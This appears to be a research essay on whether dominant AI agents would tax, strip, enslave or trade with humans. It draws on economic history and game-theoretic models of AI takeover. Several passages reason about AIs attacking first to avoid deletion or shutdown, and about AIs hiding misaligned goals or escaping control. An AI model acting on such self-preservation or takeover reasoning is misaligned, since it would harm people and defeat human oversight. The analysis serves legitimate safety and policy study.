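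Relations were often better where Europeans wanted something that Native Americans produced. Kades suggests this may explain why the French, who depended on native trappers for furs, had more peaceful relations with them than the British, who cleared forests for farms. In Acadia, in what is now eastern Canada, French settlers farmed too, but they drained tidal marshes instead of clearing much forest, which left most of the hunting grounds alone. They and the Mi'kmaq lived together in unusual peace for more than a century. Agents that could do every human job would not need people's skills as the French needed the trappers', but they might still find places to build that people did not use.

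### When do conquerors want the people's work?

Being useful to a conqueror can be dangerous in a different way. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why landowners had enslaved their workers in some countries and paid them in others. He argued that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but not all three.

Suppose a peasant can grow 10 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 4 to survive. The peasant won't work for a landowner for less than 10 sacks, so hiring the peasant leaves the landowner with nothing. If the government forbids peasants to leave, the landowner can give the peasant 4 sacks and keep 6. If the population then grows until land is scarce and one more worker adds only slightly more than 4 sacks to the harvest, a hired worker costs about as much as a serf and is less trouble. The workers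 become free, in Domar's words, "provided they stay poor", and the landowner can live off the rent from the land.

His main example is Russia. Peasants there were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The government needed a large class of soldiers and supported them by giving them estates, but peasants were leaving the centre of the country for newly conquered land along the Volga. Landowners competed for the remaining workers until the government stopped peasants from moving. Well into the nineteenth century, a Russian landowner's standing depended less on his land than on how many "souls", or registered male peasants, he owned.

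Domar also explained why an owner might keep slaves even when free people would produce more. The owner gains from freeing them only if

*free worker's output − slave's output > free worker's wage − slave's upkeep.*

If a free worker produces 14 sacks and earns 9, the owner keeps 5. If a slave produces 10 and needs 4, the owner keeps 6. Slavery produces 4 fewer sacks a year, but the owner still prefers it because the owner keeps 1 more.

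This complicates the hope that people would grow rich if AI agents were short of chips. Smith, like Salib and Goldstein, argues that scarce chips would make human work valuable and so raise wages. But the higher the wage, the more a dominant group could save by forcing people to work for only their upkeep, so valuable work would lead to good pay only if something stopped employers from using force.

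The Black Death is the obvious difficulty for Domar's theory. From 1347 it killed a large share of Europe's population and made workers scarce, yet serfdom did not return to England. Domar admitted he had no good economic explanation and suggested that English landowners were too divided to impose serfdom. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) argue in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that scarce labour raises the value of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but can also improve the alternatives for workers who escape, which discourages it. Western Europe had larger and freer towns than the east, so its peasants had better places to go. Their model also suggests that coercion works less well in industries where workers have to invest in a particular job.

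Estonia provides a better test than a comparison between whole regions. *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) uses thousands of records of the work that Estonian serfs owed their lords to compare manors that lost different numbers of people to three plagues. The last plague, in 1710–12, killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population. Scarcer labour led lords to demand substantially more from serfs, especially where the serfs had few alternatives. Local differences in plague deaths were unrelated to the conditions Raster could measure, so this is fairly strong evidence that scarcity caused the increase. Klein and Ogilvie (2018) also found that economic conditions helped shape serfdom in Bohemia, although politics mattered too.

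The lords in these cases needed living workers, whether or not those workers were willing. Agents that needed no human labour would have no economic reason to enslave people or to keep them alive as workers. While agents still needed some human labour, a person's best protection would be an alternative to working for them. For most people, that would mean having enough land and energy to refuse the work.

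### Where did colonists settle?

Spanish colonists founded Buenos Aires in 1536 in an area with few inhabitants. They could not enslave enough people to grow their food, and hunger forced them to abandon the city. They retreated upriver to Asunción, where more people lived, and enslaved the population there.

In *Reversal of Fortune*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) see this as part of a wider pattern. Colonisers who found many people could profit by forcing them to work in mines and on plantations or by taking over an existing tax system. They were more likely to settle in large numbers, and to create secure property rights for themselves, where there were few people. In 1900, Europeans made up an average of 18.7 per cent of the population in former colonies whose population density in 1500 was below the median, compared with 4.7 per cent in the more densely populated ones.

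Acemoglu and colleagues used this pattern to explain why many places that were rich in 1500 are now poor. But *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) found no such reversal when it used a different measure of urbanisation, and argued that the population figures do not properly measure density on farmland. Capital as Power's *The ‘Reversal of Fortune’* describes a rival explanation, that places with plenty of land gained more from world trade in the nineteenth century.

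These criticisms apply mostly to the explanation of modern incomes. Disease does more to complicate the explanation of where colonists settled. Malaria and yellow fever were common in many densely populated regions and killed Europeans who tried to live there, so population density may not have been the main reason Europeans stayed away.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the settled colonies became rich, but much of their native population did not survive colonisation. The settlers' secure property rights did not protect the people whose land they wanted. The Caribbean shows that even a need for labour may not protect the people already there. Its islands had many inhabitants in 1500, but most soon died of European diseases, and sugar planters then brought enslaved Africans to do the work. A conqueror who can get workers elsewhere loses little if the local population dies out, and AI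 agents could make their own workers.

### Does it pay to conquer a modern economy?

Modern wealth consists less of land and more of factories, skills and credit. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was therefore no longer profitable. If a German army looted the Bank of England, he wrote, the collapse of credit would ruin German businesses too. If Germany annexed a province and left its people their property, ordinary Germans would be no richer. Angell said that war would be futile, though he is often remembered for predicting that it would not happen.

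In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examined what occupiers extracted from industrial societies. Nazi Germany took roughly a third of France's national income during the occupation. A fairly small German force could draw on a large economy without popular support because companies wanted to stay open, workers needed wages, and officials kept collecting taxes.

Resistance could interrupt an occupier's extraction of wealth, but not always for long. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to collect reparations, miners and railway workers refused to cooperate and coal deliveries fell sharply. The German government paid the strikers by printing money until its currency collapsed. It then called off the resistance, and mine owners agreed to resume deliveries. Liberman concluded that conquest can be profitable if the occupier is ruthless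 enough and the occupied economy produces a large surplus. Angell had underestimated how many people would keep working under occupation to feed themselves.

In *Producing Security* (2005), Stephen Brooks argued that production has changed again since then. Companies now divide the making of complex goods among many countries, so an invader that captures a factory gets only one step of the process. For example, a conqueror of Taiwan's chip factories would still need machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan, and those countries could refuse to supply them. Brooks applied this argument mainly to conquest among the most advanced economies. Dividing production among countries offers much less protection to a country whose main wealth is oil or farmland.

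In the occupations Liberman studied, output depended on people working, whether or not they consented. The occupier therefore had to leave them enough to keep working, and Olson's theory of why rulers limit what they take starts from the same point. Agents that could run the factories themselves would not have this reason to limit what they took. By Brooks's argument, people would still be protected while the agents needed suppliers they did not control. They would lose that protection if the agents took over the whole supply chain, or could rebuild the missing parts faster than people could exploit the shortage.

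Conquests have become smaller but have not disappeared. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory outright, compared with 13 in which a state gave up territory because of a public threat. He later found, in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, while attempts to seize small areas remained common. States increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where they could hope to avoid a war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was much larger, which shows that the trend can break.

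Altman's pattern suggests that governments have become more wary of starting wars than of taking land. A dominant group with similar caution might begin by taking remote deserts, stretches of seabed or isolated power stations, each worth too little for people to fight over.

### Does trade prevent war?

Trading partners have something to lose by fighting, so many economists and political scientists have looked for evidence that trade prevents conflict. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), Oneal and Russett examined pairs of countries between 1950 and 1985 and found fewer military disputes where trade made up a larger share of both economies. For each pair, they used trade's share of the less dependent country's economy, because that country had less to lose from a fight.

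If trade with AI agents made up half of the human economy but one millionth of theirs, that choice would make one millionth the relevant figure. Oneal and Russett's results would then give people little reason to expect the trade to protect them, however much they depended on it.

Even among countries, the evidence that trade reduces conflict is mixed. *Globalization and Peace* (Barbieri and Schneider, 1999) reviewed the research and found no agreement that it does so in general. Barbieri's earlier study of 1870 to 1938 found that closely connected economies were more likely to have military disputes. It is hard to isolate the effect of trade, partly because peaceful countries also trade more. *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny, 2004) allowed for effects in both directions and found that conflict reduced trade, but did not find that trade reduced conflict. Britain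 and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, but they still went to war that year.

A country can have less reason to keep the peace with a trading partner when it has other partners. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with other countries. A country that can buy the same goods elsewhere loses less by attacking a supplier. AI agents that could replace human workers with machines would lose even less by attacking humans.

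*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), Saumitra Jha's study of Indian towns, examines trading partners who were hard to replace. In the Middle Ages, Muslim merchants had an advantage in Indian Ocean trade, partly because the pilgrimage to Mecca connected them to a large network of markets. Hindus could not easily copy or seize this network. Jha found that towns that had been medieval trading ports had a fifth as many Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 as similar towns elsewhere.

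Trade may also change how much people think they would lose in a conflict. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for several weeks. *Valuing Peace* (2019) reports that this shifted votes by several percentage points towards parties that favoured the peace process, and that participants became more aware of the economic risks of conflict. This is good evidence that a financial stake can change voters' minds, but Israelis and Palestinians could each do serious damage to the economy those assets depended on. Giving AI agents shares in human businesses would have a similar effect only if the agents expected to lose more from the shares falling in value than they would gain by taking the businesses' land and power.

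The Indian ports are a more hopeful case. Their lower rate of riots lasted for centuries after Europeans had broken the Muslim merchants' hold on overseas trade. Jha attributes this to local organisations and business habits that had grown up around the trade and outlived it. People might build institutions with AI agents while the agents still need people, and some of these institutions might survive after the agents no longer do. But neither community in the ports could both do without the other's labour and take everything it owned, so their history cannot show whether such institutions would restrain a group that could.

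## Would a dominant group tax people rather than strip them?

The occupiers of France left workers enough to live on because they wanted next year's output as well as this year's. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory of government on the same motive in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but he also used his army against bandits, including White Wolf's large roving force. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on.

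A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit would take it. People who expect to lose everything grow very little, so before long there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in total by taking only part of each harvest. He also gains from protecting his subjects and building things that make them more productive. Olson calls this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. A ruler who collects a third of all income will keep spending on public works until the last dollar adds only three dollars to national income, because he collects one of those three. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

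A ruler has reason to tax people rather than strip them only if he expects to be there to collect. One who cares only about the next year gains by seizing anything worth more than a year's tax on it, and one who doesn't care about the future at all behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thinks subjects therefore had a selfish reason to mean it when they said "long live the king".

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that stationary bandit theory treats a dictator as roughly a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. AI agents might fit the theory better than human dictators do. Thompson applies the theory to superintelligence and argues that using as few resources as possible would help an AI reach almost any goal.

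### Can people punish the AI, or leave?

Thompson models an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that people own. He starts with people in a strong position, then weakens that position step by step. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) describes his paper as a welcome contribution to a literature that needs more formal models, but not the final word.

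At first, people can punish theft. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. Suppose the AI gains 40 from buying and 100 from an unpunished theft, but loses 50 if people take the zinc back and fine it. It will buy if it expects punishment. If a theft costs people 30, they will punish it when punishment costs 20, but not when it costs 50. The AI can therefore get away with small thefts, much as a shop may put up with some shoplifting because a guard would cost more. People might still punish a small theft to discourage later ones, but the model covers only one theft at a time. A dominant group is by definition too strong for people to deter in this way.

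Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. Each year it can buy zinc, steal everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. If it steals everything, it gets a large haul in the first year but much less afterwards, because some people move to a rival's territory for good and take part of the mining capacity with them. A patient AI therefore skims. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

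Fleeing to a rival AI helps people only if the rival takes less than the AI they are leaving. Thompson suggests the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. People also have to be able to bring something valuable with them. Miners can bring their skills and tools, but farmers would have to leave their fields behind. If all the strong AIs belong to one dominant group, people have no rival to flee to.

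### When does taxing pay better than stripping?

In Thompson's third case, people face a single AI and cannot leave. The AI can strip them of everything at once or tax them lightly enough that they keep working. People have no moves in this game, but taking everything would leave them little reason to produce more, which restrains the AI.

Let *S* be the first haul from stripping, *s* the yearly yield after that, and *T* the yearly tax. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values a payoff one year later compared with the same payoff now. The two choices are worth

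*taxing for ever = T + dT + d²T + … = T ÷ (1 − d)*

*stripping = S + ds + d²s + … = S + ds ÷ (1 − d).*

Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good when

*d × (S − s) ≥ S − T.*

Suppose stripping brings in 100 in the first year and 5 a year afterwards, while taxing brings in 30 every year. Taxing is then worth more if the discount factor *d* is above 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. When *d* is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stripping 145, but when *d* is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stripping 105.

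Restraint is a kind of investment. By taxing, the AI gives up 70 this year and gets 25 more in every later year, a return of about 36 per cent. In general,

*yearly return on restraint = (T − s) ÷ (S − T).*

When people can flee to a rival, the same condition determines whether the AI skims. In both cases Thompson assumes that buying zinc is worth less to the AI than even the small yield it gets after stripping, so the AI never trades. His "rational autocrat" still expropriates, because it takes from people without paying them, but it stops before it ruins them.

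### What if the agents use the land themselves?

In Thompson's model, stripping yields little in later years because he counts only what the AI can still take from people who see no point in working hard. But AI agents could remove the people and put solar panels on the land. Suppose the panels would bring in 40 a year. Stripping then yields 100 now and 40 in each later year, against 30 a year from taxing, so AI agents would gain more by stripping however patient they were. Taxing would match stripping only at a discount factor of 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.17, and a discount factor cannot exceed 1.

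| Yearly yield after stripping | Lowest discount factor at which taxing pays | Return on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 25 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 29 | 0.99 | 1.4% |
| 40 | none | negative |

Taxing can win only if *T* is greater than *s*. Thompson assumes that it is, but gives no argument for this when the agents could use the land themselves. A tax can come only from what people produce beyond what they need to stay alive and keep working, and removing people frees the resources that supported them. His assumption therefore amounts to

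*value of what people produce − what they must keep > value of the same resources in the agents' own use.*

This is the same comparison as between feeding a worker and covering the wheat field with solar panels, so the assumption could hold at first but fail once a machine could do the worker's job with much less energy.

Thompson describes the worry that people use resources, such as land, that a superintelligence wants, but his model leaves this out because the AI gets only zinc from people. He says people's comparative advantage would make their output useful to the AI, but that output isn't necessarily worth more than the land. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a strong buyer pays for something only if nobody sells it more cheaply. A tax on human output would likewise be worth no more to the AI than the cost of getting the same output elsewhere.

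The agents also needn't treat everyone alike. They might tax a mine that pays 6 a year in tax and would yield only 2 without its miners, but clear a farm that pays 1 and would yield 3 under solar panels. Even if *T* exceeded *s* for humanity as a whole, many people could lose everything.

### How patient would AI agents be?

If human work is worth at least as much as the resources it uses, the dominant group's patience becomes important. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because software with backups, unlike people, has no natural lifespan, so almost all of its existence lies in the future.

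Even agents that expected to live for ever might do better to strip people than to tax them, because they could immediately invest what they seized. In the first example, restraint earns 36 per cent a year. If the agents' own industry were doubling every year, investing the seized goods in it would earn 100 per cent. Growth that fast could not last, and taxing might become the better choice once it slowed, but by then the agents would already have taken everything.

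The agents may also doubt that they can hold on to a territory. Olson notes that war makes a ruler plan less far ahead for any particular piece of land, even if he is confident of ruling somewhere. Suppose the agents value next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's but have only a 70 per cent chance of still controlling the people they tax. Their effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is below the 0.74 they need to prefer taxing to stripping. Rival AIs could therefore make things worse for people who can't escape to them, by giving each AI a reason to take what it can before it loses control.

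Some researchers hope to build AIs that care only about the near future, since such systems would have less reason to plan a takeover. But in Thompson's model, an AI like that would take more from people if it did end up in control.

People also have to believe that the agents will be patient. If people expect to lose their savings later, they will invest less now, which lowers the tax they can pay and makes stripping them more attractive. Thompson suggests that an AI might limit its own power for this reason, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. Olson doubts such promises from an autocrat, because no judge can overrule the autocrat, who could always become less patient.

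### Could people refuse to produce?

Thompson's last case is an AI that expects only one chance to take from people. He bases it on *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, beeswax and rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave with what they stole, while villagers could not flee or easily pursue them.

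Villagers could, however, choose how much to store. Suppose a caravan can earn 60 by staying home, 80 by trading, 100 by robbing a well-stocked village and 20 by robbing a bare one. The caravan robs the villagers if they collect plenty of ivory and rubber, but if they keep only what they need to live, it stays home and both sides miss out on trade.

The villagers solved this by trading on credit. A caravan paid in advance with goods such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco, and came back for the ivory or rubber months or even years later. The caravan could not steal rubber that was still in the forest. Paying in advance is worth the wait if 80 × *d* is more than 60, so a discount factor *d* above 0.75 is enough. Villagers who failed to deliver risked being robbed of what little they had. The villagers' debts also gave the caravan a reason to keep them alive and to punish other caravans that attacked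 them.

Leeson finds few mentions of credit before 1850, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, and many afterwards, when ivory, rubber and wax had replaced them. This fits his theory, since villagers could leave rubber unharvested so that there was none to steal, but raiders could still capture the villagers themselves. It is only moderate evidence, because most of the travellers whose reports he uses visited after 1850.

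In Thompson's version, people dig only enough zinc for themselves, and the AI decides whether to steal it, ignore them or pay in advance for more. If the AI is patient enough, it pays, and people receive the highest payoff anywhere in his model, the same as when they could punish theft. This seems to conflict with his claim that their welfare gets worse with each case. Leeson points out that a caravan without competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they would have had without trade. Some villagers did much better, and one traveller complained that people already had so much cloth that they would sell nothing or asked more than his party could afford. A dominant group that bought as a single party could pay close to the minimum people would accept.

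The credit case also assumes that people keep enough to live on while they withhold their work. Leeson's villagers had to keep some provisions, but these were worth less to the caravans than trade was. Thompson assumes that robbers gain less from people who produce only for themselves than they would by ignoring them. That may be true if the agents want only zinc, but people who refuse to dig it still need fields, water and fuel, which the agents may also want.

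Some villages in Leeson's model held much of their wealth as slaves and livestock, which they could not leave in the forest until a caravan had paid. Even the most patient caravan would take that wealth if it was worth more than trade. Likewise, if trade with people is worth 80 to the agents and people's land is worth 100, the agents will take the land. People can withhold goods they have yet to produce by refusing to work, but they can't withhold land that way.

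Villages whose wealth was harder to hide but worth less than trade asked caravans for tribute before doing business. Patient traders paid, and their tribute helped cover the villages' losses when less patient traders attacked. AI agents might accept a similar charge for access to human work they valued. But they would pay no more than they gained by trading instead of taking, and nothing if taking became the better option.

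### Does ruin require three failures at once?

Thompson concludes that an AI will take everything only if people cannot enforce their rules, they have no way out, and the AI is impatient. He argues that if people's enforcement power, their ability to leave, or the AI's patience is strong enough, full confiscation will not be the AI's best choice.

That is too optimistic if the agents can use what they seize. Patience no longer protects people once *s* exceeds *T*, as in the solar panel example. Threatening to leave doesn't protect them either, because agents who want the land lose nothing they value when its owners move away. Fleeing might still save people's lives if a rival had room for them, but it would not deter the seizure. A large enough fine can protect people even when their work is worthless to the AI, but only if the AI is too weak to avoid paying it.

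Thompson has shown that a group that is strong and indifferent to human welfare will not necessarily ruin humans. But if the group is too strong to punish, his result also requires human work to be worth more than the resources that support it, which Yudkowsky and others doubt.

### Would the agents enslave people?

The credit game leaves out the option of forcing people to work. Villagers who kept their stores empty were in effect on strike, and a caravan that soon moved on could not watch them all year. Agents with cheap robots and cameras could watch people all year, and might threaten to take their food unless they dug the zinc.

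Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people, but thinks self-interest would keep it from needless cruelty. An owner who wanted the most from people over many years would provide food, healthcare and even education whenever these raised output by more than they cost, and would avoid torture that made people less productive.

A dominant group's self-interest protects people only if they are hard to replace. Suppose a well-treated worker yields 10 a year for 20 years, while an overworked one yields 16 a year but lasts only 8 years. If a replacement costs 100, the owner nets 5 a year from good treatment and 3.5 from overwork. If a replacement costs 40, the owner nets 8 from good treatment and 11 from overwork, and so profits more by working people to death. Agents that could build a machine to do the job might be able to replace people very cheaply. Self-interest also would not rule out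 threats and beatings if they increased output.

According to Olson, hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. He cites a survey of ethnographic accounts in which slavery is almost absent from the simplest societies but common in more advanced farming ones. Agents with no use for human labour would likewise have no reason to enslave anyone.

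### How well would taxed people live?

A ruler who takes less than everything may still take a great deal. Olson argues that a self-interested autocrat raises taxes until any further increase would discourage so much work that he would collect less. Suppose people would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and output falls by 1 unit for every percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50 per cent. People then produce 50 units, hand over 25 and keep 25, which is 75 fewer than they would have without the tax.

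Both sides could gain from reducing this waste. *Efficient Plunder* argues that such shared incentives limit how destructive even a world of violent thieves can become. But the ruler may keep the whole gain. If the agents knew that people could produce 100 and needed 10 to live, they could demand a fixed 90 and punish anyone who fell short. People would have a reason to work at full capacity, which would eliminate the waste, but they would keep 10 instead of 25. Olson notes that Stalin's system of hidden taxes took a larger share of output than any earlier regime had, and AI agents could know far more than his regime did about what each person could produce.

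Taxation could also leave people better off than they are now. If the agents' technology made people ten times as productive, the same 50 per cent tax would leave them with 250, compared with the 100 they could produce untaxed without the technology. An encompassing interest would give the agents a reason to share that technology if they gained more from making people productive than from using the same machines and energy themselves.

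Olson's rancher keeps only as many cattle as earn back the cost of their grass. Similarly, agents that wanted as much tax revenue as possible would have a reason to raise children who would later pay tax, but little reason to support people too old or ill to work, unless workers produced more when someone looked after their relatives.

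## Could shared property and contract law protect the weaker side?

In Thompson's model, people depend on the AI's patience and on how much their work is worth to it. Salib and Goldstein ask whether people could make peace more likely by changing the law while they still can. Today an AI system is property. Its owner can switch it off, retrain it or delete it with the backing of the police and courts, and nobody is legally required to keep a promise made to it.

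This gives both sides a reason to strike first. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal will want to replace it, and an AI that foresees this will want to prevent it, because it can't achieve anything once the company has deleted it. Salib and Goldstein count anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals as an attack, so people could attack an AI just by switching it off. The alternative is to ignore the other side:

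| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore people | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking gets the AIs 1,000 instead of nothing if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people don't. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects assumptions that seem reasonable: the winner gains resources, fighting destroys some of them, and it is better to attack than to be caught defending.

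Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only for a narrow range of payoffs. Suppose people could get 5,000 by making the AIs work for them, and the law required them to give the AIs a share. The AIs would obey if their share were more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting, and people would prefer this to leaving the AIs alone if they kept more than 3,000. Giving the AIs 1,500 satisfies both conditions, but no division would if the total were 4,000 or less. The AIs might also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that made them give up so much.

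### What would contracts change?

The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller who cannot trust each other don't trade, and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court will make a cheat pay, they trade and each gets 3.

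The AIs would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damaged them or their property. If an AI couldn't own property, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, and if it couldn't sue, a customer could threaten to wreck it unless it lowered its price. Companies already have all these rights, although they aren't human and pursue their own goals.

The two sides can trade repeatedly, but an attack ends the relationship. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and an attack is worth 5,000, each side gains 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that self-interest would then lead both sides to respect the law.

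### How long would trade have to last?

The figure of 1,667 assumes that a payoff in the distant future is worth as much as one today. By the formula used for endless taxation, trading for ever with a discount factor of *d* per trade is worth

*3 ÷ (1 − d).*

This reaches 5,000 only if *d* is at least 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would, in general, just mean that more trades were needed. That is true if *d* is 0.9995, when the two sides need 3,583 trades instead of 1,667. But if *d* is 0.999, no number of trades is enough, because even endless trade is worth only 3,000.

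The formal argument in the appendix doesn't settle the matter because it leaves out discounting. It uses smaller numbers and only three rounds. Each trade is worth 4 and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 10, so three trades are worth 12, which is more than an attack. With discounting, three trades are worth more than an attack only if the discount factor *d* is above about 0.82. If *d* is below 0.6, even endless trade is worth less than an attack.

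Whether 0.9994 is demanding depends on how often the two sides trade. If they traded once a year, they would have to value a payoff more than 1,100 years away at half as much as one today. If they traded once a day, they would need a yearly discount factor of only about 0.8, which many people and companies could meet. Daily trade would be worth 1,095 a year, about a fifth of what an attack would bring. The number of trades therefore matters less than the value of a year's trade relative to everything an attacker could seize.

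A more serious problem is that an attack in this model sets both sides' totals for the whole game, replacing anything they earned earlier. An AI that has earned 4,000 from trade and then attacks ends up with 5,000, as if it had never traded. In reality, an AI that had spent years buying computing time to search for prime numbers would still have the primes after attacking. If attackers keep what they have earned, peace no longer holds in the three-round game. After two trades each side has 8, and a side that attacks a peaceful opponent in the last round would finish with 18 instead of 12. Both sides can predict this, so each would do better to attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first.

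Salib and Goldstein note that peace requires a game with no fixed end. If attackers keep their earnings, future trades must also be worth more than an attack. A long history of trade isn't enough. If the agents expected to automate the last useful human job in a particular year, they would have a reason to attack once fewer than 1,667 trades remained, and people would have a reason to attack before that.

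Trade may also make people more valuable to attack, because it makes them richer, but the model keeps the value of an attack at 5,000. Suppose people saved half of what they earned from the first 1,667 trades and a conqueror could take it. An attack would then be worth about 7,500, and peace would require roughly a further 2,500 trades, not 1,667.

### What if each side fears the other?

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, both sides attacking remains an equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will cooperate.

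Suppose one side thinks there is a chance *p* that the other will attack, and trade is worth *X*. Trading is the better choice if

*(1 − p) × X > (1 − p) × 5,000 + p × 1,000.*

Without discounting, this gives:

| Trades expected | Value of trade | Trading is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 1,834 | 5,502 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 83% |

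At 1,667 trades, attacking first becomes the better choice once a player sees a chance of just over one in a thousand that the other will attack. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test called risk dominance. In a symmetrical game like this one, a choice passes if it is the better one when the other player is equally likely to make either choice. Trade passes only if it is worth more than 6,000. In the appendix, Salib and Goldstein say that peace is the only outcome that passes, but with payoffs of 12 for trading, 10 for a one-sided attack and 2 for war, the two choices are tied.

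Salib and Goldstein think law can help by letting each side show the other what it intends. People could give AIs rights before any AI was strong enough to attack. This would cost people money, since they could have kept everything the AIs produced, so the AIs would have some reason to believe that people meant to cooperate. But people might find it hard to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would quickly unite to override those rights if AIs did something terrible. The ability to override them makes early rights safer, but also less reassuring to the AIs, who might worry about being blamed for something another AI had done.

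If the agents could win even when people struck first, they would have little need to attack out of fear, but people's readiness to defend themselves would also do little to deter the agents. The agents would decide by comparing what they could take with what they could earn from trade. The law would affect that decision only if it made trade more valuable or if people could still enforce it.

### Do the incentives survive as AI gets stronger?

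Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it lost its reasons to cooperate with people. It would need cheap weapons that killed people, left everything else intact, and worked too fast for people to destroy resources in revenge. Or it would need so much time, computing power and energy that it never had to give up one task to do another. They add that greater power could even reduce conflict, because an AI short of energy might invent fusion reactors and then no longer compete with people for electricity.

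This understates the AI's incentive to attack because it includes the losses from war and the benefits of trade but omits what the AI could gain by taking what people have. Suppose people's land and power stations are worth 100 to an AI, it would lose 20 in a war, and continued trade is worth 30. The AI would gain 80 by attacking and 30 by trading, so it would do better to attack. The AI's greater ability may make a human mechanic more valuable to it, but it also makes the mechanic's land more valuable.

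The fusion example has a similar problem, because an AI with plentiful energy would have a lasting reason to hire people only if it stayed short of chips.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once people have no comparative advantage left. They write "We are dead either way" about AIs strong enough to overpower humanity with little risk. Their proposal is for AIs that might win a war but could also lose it.

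Property and contract rights could help AIs that out-produce humans become dominant. An AI that could own property might use its earnings to buy chips, weapons or political influence, and attack once it was sure of winning. People who might have survived an earlier war would then have no chance. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to buy weapons or influence, or to improve themselves without human supervision, and requiring them to disclose how they use their computing power. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely and any general right to privacy. An AI with property could be fined for breaking these rules. Because a violation might not have caused any harm yet, the fine would depend on how much it helped the AI escape control.

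They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. People could manage with older chips, so the loss would hurt the AIs far more. This threat is more believable than one to burn food or power stations, but it would deter only AIs that both still needed new chips and could not protect the factories.

### Would AIs with legal freedom have less reason to cheat?

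Barnett supports much the same rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects misaligned agents to appear well before any agent is strong enough to take over the world. An agent whose owner could delete it for having the wrong goals would have a reason to hide those goals or escape. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue its goals openly. He thinks people would lose little by granting these rights if the agents turned out to share human goals, since the agents could give their earnings away. He would also keep some controls on AIs.

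A critic in the discussion compared this to giving burglars money so that they no longer need to break in, arguing that whatever the law allows, an AI that wants something it forbids will look for a way to get it. Barnett replied that people also want different things but mostly live in peace, because the law makes cooperation worthwhile. He argued that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would probably get more of them by earning money than by stealing, since a thief risks imprisonment or deletion. He made an exception for AIs that valued theft for its own sake, which he thought would be rare.

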